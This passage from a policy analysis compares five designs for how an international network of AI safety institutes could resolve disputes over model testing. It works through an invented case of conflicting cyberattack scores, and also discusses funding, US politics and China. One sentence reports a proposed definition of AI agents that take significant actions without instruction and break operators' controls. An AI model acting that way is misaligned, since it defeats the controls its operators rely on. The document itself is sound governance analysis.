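Bommasani suggested that the NeurIPS conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, could start building consensus with a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' views. Agreement on two of his sample subjects would be useful to the institutes: which evaluations count as the state of the art, and which measurements should decide whether a law covers a model. He answered the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists once did too, and that people who disagree about the dangers can still agree on how to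 measure them.

The Network's members did something similar when they met alongside NeurIPS in San Diego and reached their preliminary consensus on testing. NIST recorded that people from industry and technical organisations attended. But government institutes ran the process, so the wider research community did not have the role Bommasani had in mind.

### Five designs

These plans, together with existing bodies in other fields, suggest five designs for the Network:

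- **Government-approved assessment.** Scientists write a report and governments approve it, as at the IPCC or under the Oxford plan.
- **Independent annual synthesis.** A chair and a team of scientists control the text, as with the International AI Safety Report.
- **Standing committee with case panels.** A permanent group of experts appoints a few members to advise on each disputed model. The EU panel's rapporteurs and contributors come closest.
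- **Method-comparison body.** Institutes repeat one another's tests under common rules and explain any differences, as measurement laboratories do.
- **Loose cooperation.** Institutes share what they choose with whomever they choose, and no central body exists.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties and describes the case against attempting one soon. Some researchers favour loose cooperation because they think that rivalry between governments and the slow work of negotiating and ratifying an agreement make a new institution unrealistic. They would strengthen the existing mixture of summits, standards bodies and institutes, and let different countries join different parts of it.

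### A disagreement three weeks before release

This case and its figures are invented. Two members of the Network have tested a firm's new model on simulated break-ins to company networks. Each drew 100 tasks at random from the same large pool. The members have agreed that a model is dangerous enough to need special precautions if it can solve more than 50 per cent of these tasks with its safeguards off. Institute A reports 62 per cent and Institute B reports 38 per cent. The firm says both scores are too high, because its own test of the public version, with safeguards on, gave 20 per cent. It plans to release the model in 21 days.

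Luck in the choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation. Each institute's score has a margin of about 9.7 points, so the normalised error is

24 / √(9.7² + 9.7²) ≈ 1.75,

well above the limit of 1. The real cause, which nobody has noticed yet, is that A gave the model two attempts at each task and B gave it one. If the model had a 38 per cent chance of success at every attempt, it would fail twice in a row 0.62 × 0.62, or 38 per cent, of the time. It would therefore solve 62 per cent of the tasks within two attempts.

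#### Government-approved assessment

The Oxford plan's council would meet three times a year, so regulators might wait about four months for it to approve a sentence. The working group on risks would meet every two weeks and could publish a preliminary draft without waiting for the council. It might publish one by day 20, but would probably base it on published research, because neither institute's result is public. On release day, regulators would have the previous year's findings on AI and cyberattacks, and perhaps a draft that no government had endorsed.

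#### Independent annual synthesis

The chair and writers could start work without asking any government. They too would have to rely on published evidence, and the UN Panel's first brief came out about ten weeks after the breach that prompted it. At that pace, a brief on this model would arrive around day 70, seven weeks after release. Until then, regulators would have only the general guidance in the last edition. If that guidance explained that extra attempts raise scores, an alert official might ask both institutes how many attempts they had allowed.

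#### Standing committee with case panels

The committee's chair appoints five members on day 1, and staff check them for conflicts of interest on day 2. By day 4 the members have both institutes' logs and the firm's test results. They hear from the firm on day 8 and deliver a short opinion on day 14, including their level of confidence and any dissent.

When the panel counts only the first attempts in A's logs, A's score falls to 41 per cent, which explains most of the gap. But B's logs contain only one attempt at each task, so the panel cannot check how much a second attempt would have added to B's score. The schedule also depends on agreeing access in advance. Under the EU's procedure, the AI Office can take two weeks just to decide on a request for a firm's records.

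#### Method-comparison body

Technicians at A and B exchange their settings on day 2 and find that they differ. A recalculates its score from its logs. B has the model try each task again and finishes on day 9. A third institute checks the figures, and regulators receive them on day 11.

| | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Institute A, 100 tasks | 41% | 62% |
| Institute B, 100 tasks | 38% | 57% |
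| Both, 200 tasks | 39.5% (33–46%) | 59.5% (53–66%) |

The institutes now agree. The ranges in the last row also put the model below the threshold with one attempt and above it with two. The members never specified how many attempts the threshold allows, and the technicians have no mandate to say which rule better reflects the danger.

#### Loose cooperation

Nobody is required to do anything. If the two directors trust each other, they could find the cause of the dispute in one telephone call by day 2, faster than any committee. If their governments are quarrelling, or if either institute has promised the firm to keep its results secret, each institute reports only to its own government. Regulators in A's country then prepare for a dangerous model, while those in B's do not. The other eight members may hear about the dispute from the press or the firm.

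### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are for advice on a particular model before its release, as in the invented case. A design that does badly here may be excellent for another purpose. A "good" rating for cost means the design is cheap.

| | Government-approved assessment | Independent annual synthesis | Committee with case panels | Method-comparison body | Loose cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
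| Credibility | Good: scientists check each change | Good: many outside reviewers | Fair: experts cannot rerun tests | Good: institutes repeat the tests | Poor: nobody has to resolve conflicts |
| Relevance | Poor: too general for one model | Fair: explains the type of risk | Good: answers the regulator's question | Fair: explains scores, not danger | Fair: depends on what institutes share |
| Legitimacy | Good: governments accept the text | Fair: governments only comment | Fair: five people advise ten members | Fair: richer institutes run most tests | Poor: most members have no say |
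| Speed | Poor: months or years | Poor: weeks for a brief, a year for a full report | Good: two weeks if access is ready | Good: under two weeks for automated tests | Fair: a day or never |
| Cost | Poor: many experts and large meetings | Fair: one secretariat and many writers | Fair: a permanent staff and paid members | Good: the institutes already have laboratories | Good: no new body |
| Access to confidential evidence | Poor: mainly published research | Poor: published research | Good: a few members can read the records | Good: testers already have the model | Fair: depends on private agreements |
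| Resistance to capture | Fair: firms have no vote, but governments can cut awkward findings | Fair: the chair decides but needs a host's money | Fair: a firm gains much by swaying three people | Good: another laboratory can expose a biased test | Poor: firms can favour the most lenient institute |

The method-comparison body has the most good ratings, but adding up the ratings would be a mistake because regulators need different things at different times. Even a technically perfect comparison leaves regulators with one score below the threshold and another above it. The two designs that score worst on speed could be best for a treaty negotiation, where governments have years to prepare and need a text they will all stand by.

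### Joint retests and a panel to interpret them

The best arrangement for the Network combines the method-comparison body with the standing committee. The institutes can find out why their scores differ, but they have an interest in defending their own methods and no mandate to judge the danger. The committee can give an independent judgement but has no laboratory in which to investigate the scores itself.

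In the invented case, the panel would start work on day 1 and receive the comparison on day 11. By day 15 it could advise that the two-attempt score is the better guide, because criminals can usually try again, unless a failed attempt would alert the defenders. It could also explain that the threshold measures ability without safeguards, whereas the firm's 20 per cent figure is evidence about whether its safeguards work, which neither institute has tested. Regulators would then have six days to request such a test, negotiate a delay or let the release go ahead.

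The Network doesn't need its own annual report. Two global reports already exist and compete for the same experts, and their writers could use the published comparisons. Finlay's proposed link to the UN Panel would still be worth having. She also wanted the Global Dialogue to bring together international reports that had largely developed separately, including a forthcoming AI safety report from the global South.

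Three rules would make the combination harder to avoid or manipulate. First, any member would have to notify the secretariat when its result and another member's fall on opposite sides of an agreed threshold, or when their normalised error is above 1. The notice would need to contain only the scores and settings, so most of the firm's secrets would not be shared. Second, an institute that had not tested the model would lead the comparison. Third, nobody from the firm or either testing institute could sit on the case panel, though the panel would question all three.

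Adan and colleagues suggested permanent British and American places in the secretariat. This was reasonable in 2024, when those two institutes did most of the organising, but it looks riskier now. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* reports that the US center hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed them within days, and that the replacement resigned after a few months. Britain's institute is more stable, but it would often be a party to the disputes. It would be safer to rotate the places and have a few staff who work for no member.

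The committee costed earlier, with 20 members and ten staff, would need about CHF 3.8 million a year, or CHF 380,000 from each of the network's ten members. The retests would use laboratories that the institutes already pay for. Basing contributions on the size of each economy would be fairer to Kenya, but the United States would then owe by far the largest share and could do serious damage by leaving. Capping each member's share at 20 per cent would limit the damage.

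Members could test the arrangement on a model that anyone can download, so they would need no firm's consent and an embarrassing mistake would do little harm. They could also learn how long a comparison takes, since the invented schedule assumes that everyone answers promptly and nothing breaks. An automated test fits that schedule, but an uplift study with human volunteers would probably take too long.

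### When members have different powers

An American firm that lets the British institute test its model may not want the result shared with the EU's AI Office, which can impose fines. Adan and colleagues gave this as one reason why firms and individual institutes should arrange access to unreleased models between themselves. They also feared that sharing such access across the whole Network could spread dangerous technical information to countries with weaker security.

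Members of the network can share test results and still make their own decisions, as chemical regulators do. Only institutes that already had access to a model would rerun a test on it, so firms would not have to give anyone new access. Members with no legal powers would gain the most, because a second institute's result would strengthen their case when they ask a firm for better safeguards.

This reply fails if firms can predict how the EU will use the results. The AI Office might demand documents because of a notice that two institutes had placed a model above a danger threshold. Firms that cooperate voluntarily could respond by giving institutes less access, which would leave the Network with fewer results to compare. Members could promise not to use a notice as the sole basis for a fine, but the EU could hardly promise to ignore a serious danger.

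Scholefield and colleagues propose removing the difference in powers by treaty. Developers using more than a certain amount of computing power would have to submit their models, security and management to audits, and a network of institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would probably need to recognise one another's results, because some tests require security clearances that a government gives only to its own staff. This would answer the objection in principle, but governments that have not agreed to share a secretariat seem very unlikely to give foreign institutes the power to stop their companies' work.

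### When the United States objects to a central body

The United States voted against the UN Panel and missed the two most recent joint testing exercises. In August its government finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the result a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders could not tell whether it prevented firms from sharing models with foreign governments.

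The framework follows an order that President Trump signed on 2 June. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers may give the US government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners. If a firm planned to release a model 40 days after finishing it, and the government used the full 30, a foreign institute would have at most ten days, which is too short even for the fast schedule in the invented case.

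One reply is that the proposed body would compare measurements and publish advice, with no authority over the United States. American officials have been willing to work on measurement. They hosted the San Diego meeting and drafted much of what became the Network's guide. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a new definition that would help institutes compare incidents. The definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without being told to and that break the operator's controls, but excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent with hidden instructions.

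American policy can also change quickly. The September request led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, but the request lasted only weeks. Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* treated the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents. American firms also have a reason to support common measurements, since with one accepted test they would not have to argue over ten different scores.

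The reply is fairly good on politics but weak on the network's practical dependence on the United States. The other nine members could set up the secretariat without the United States and compare results on European models or any model that people can download. But if the US government told an American firm to withhold an unreleased model, the other members could not compare results on it, and early warning matters most for those models.

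The American government might struggle to take part even if it wanted to. The US center, whose budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, has lost staff, N+ reports. A bill introduced in November by congressmen Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make government reviews compulsory, with a 30-day period that officials could extend by another 30. But it would give the model to the National Security Agency, according to MeriTalk. An intelligence agency would probably classify more of its findings than a standards agency does, so the United States could share less with the Network even as it learned more about frontier models.

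LBC reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards, and to make this the main subject of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. That could win political support for common measurements, but it could also tie a modest technical project to a much larger argument about regulation, which Trump has said he will resist. The secretariat would be more likely to survive if members created it separately, through a short agreement between institutes.

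### When China is outside the Network

A body that excludes one of the two leading AI powers will miss some of the most capable models. It may also look like an alliance rather than a source of neutral measurements. The US government's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence through the Network strengthens that impression.

Members could start by involving Chinese researchers instead of the Chinese government. Adan and colleagues suggested inviting specific institutions as observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed laboratory that built a widely used platform for testing models. Another was the China Academy for Information and Communications Technology, which also tests AI models but belongs to a ministry, so other members might be more wary of it. The Network could also invite China as an associate member for selected work, as Britain did when it invited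 Chinese officials to some meetings at Bletchley Park.

Comparing methods suits this kind of limited contact. An institute in Shanghai and one in London could run the same published tasks on a model both had downloaded, then compare scores without revealing secrets. The Network can already test Chinese models whose developers release them for download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. If Chinese laboratories repeated those tests and got the same results, their government would find it harder to dismiss an unfavourable score as American propaganda.

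But this cooperation could not safely include the most useful techniques, because better elicitation helps testers find dangerous abilities but may also help a rival get more out of its own models. The United States might refuse to give China even observer status, and China might see the offer as an insult. Ho and colleagues warned that clubs of like-minded countries can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to persuade others to join later.

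The G20 includes China, so Britain could use its presidency to discuss common testing rules before they become fixed. But this would not give the Network access to unreleased Chinese models. Unless a Chinese developer agreed to early testing, a case panel could begin work only after its model was in use.
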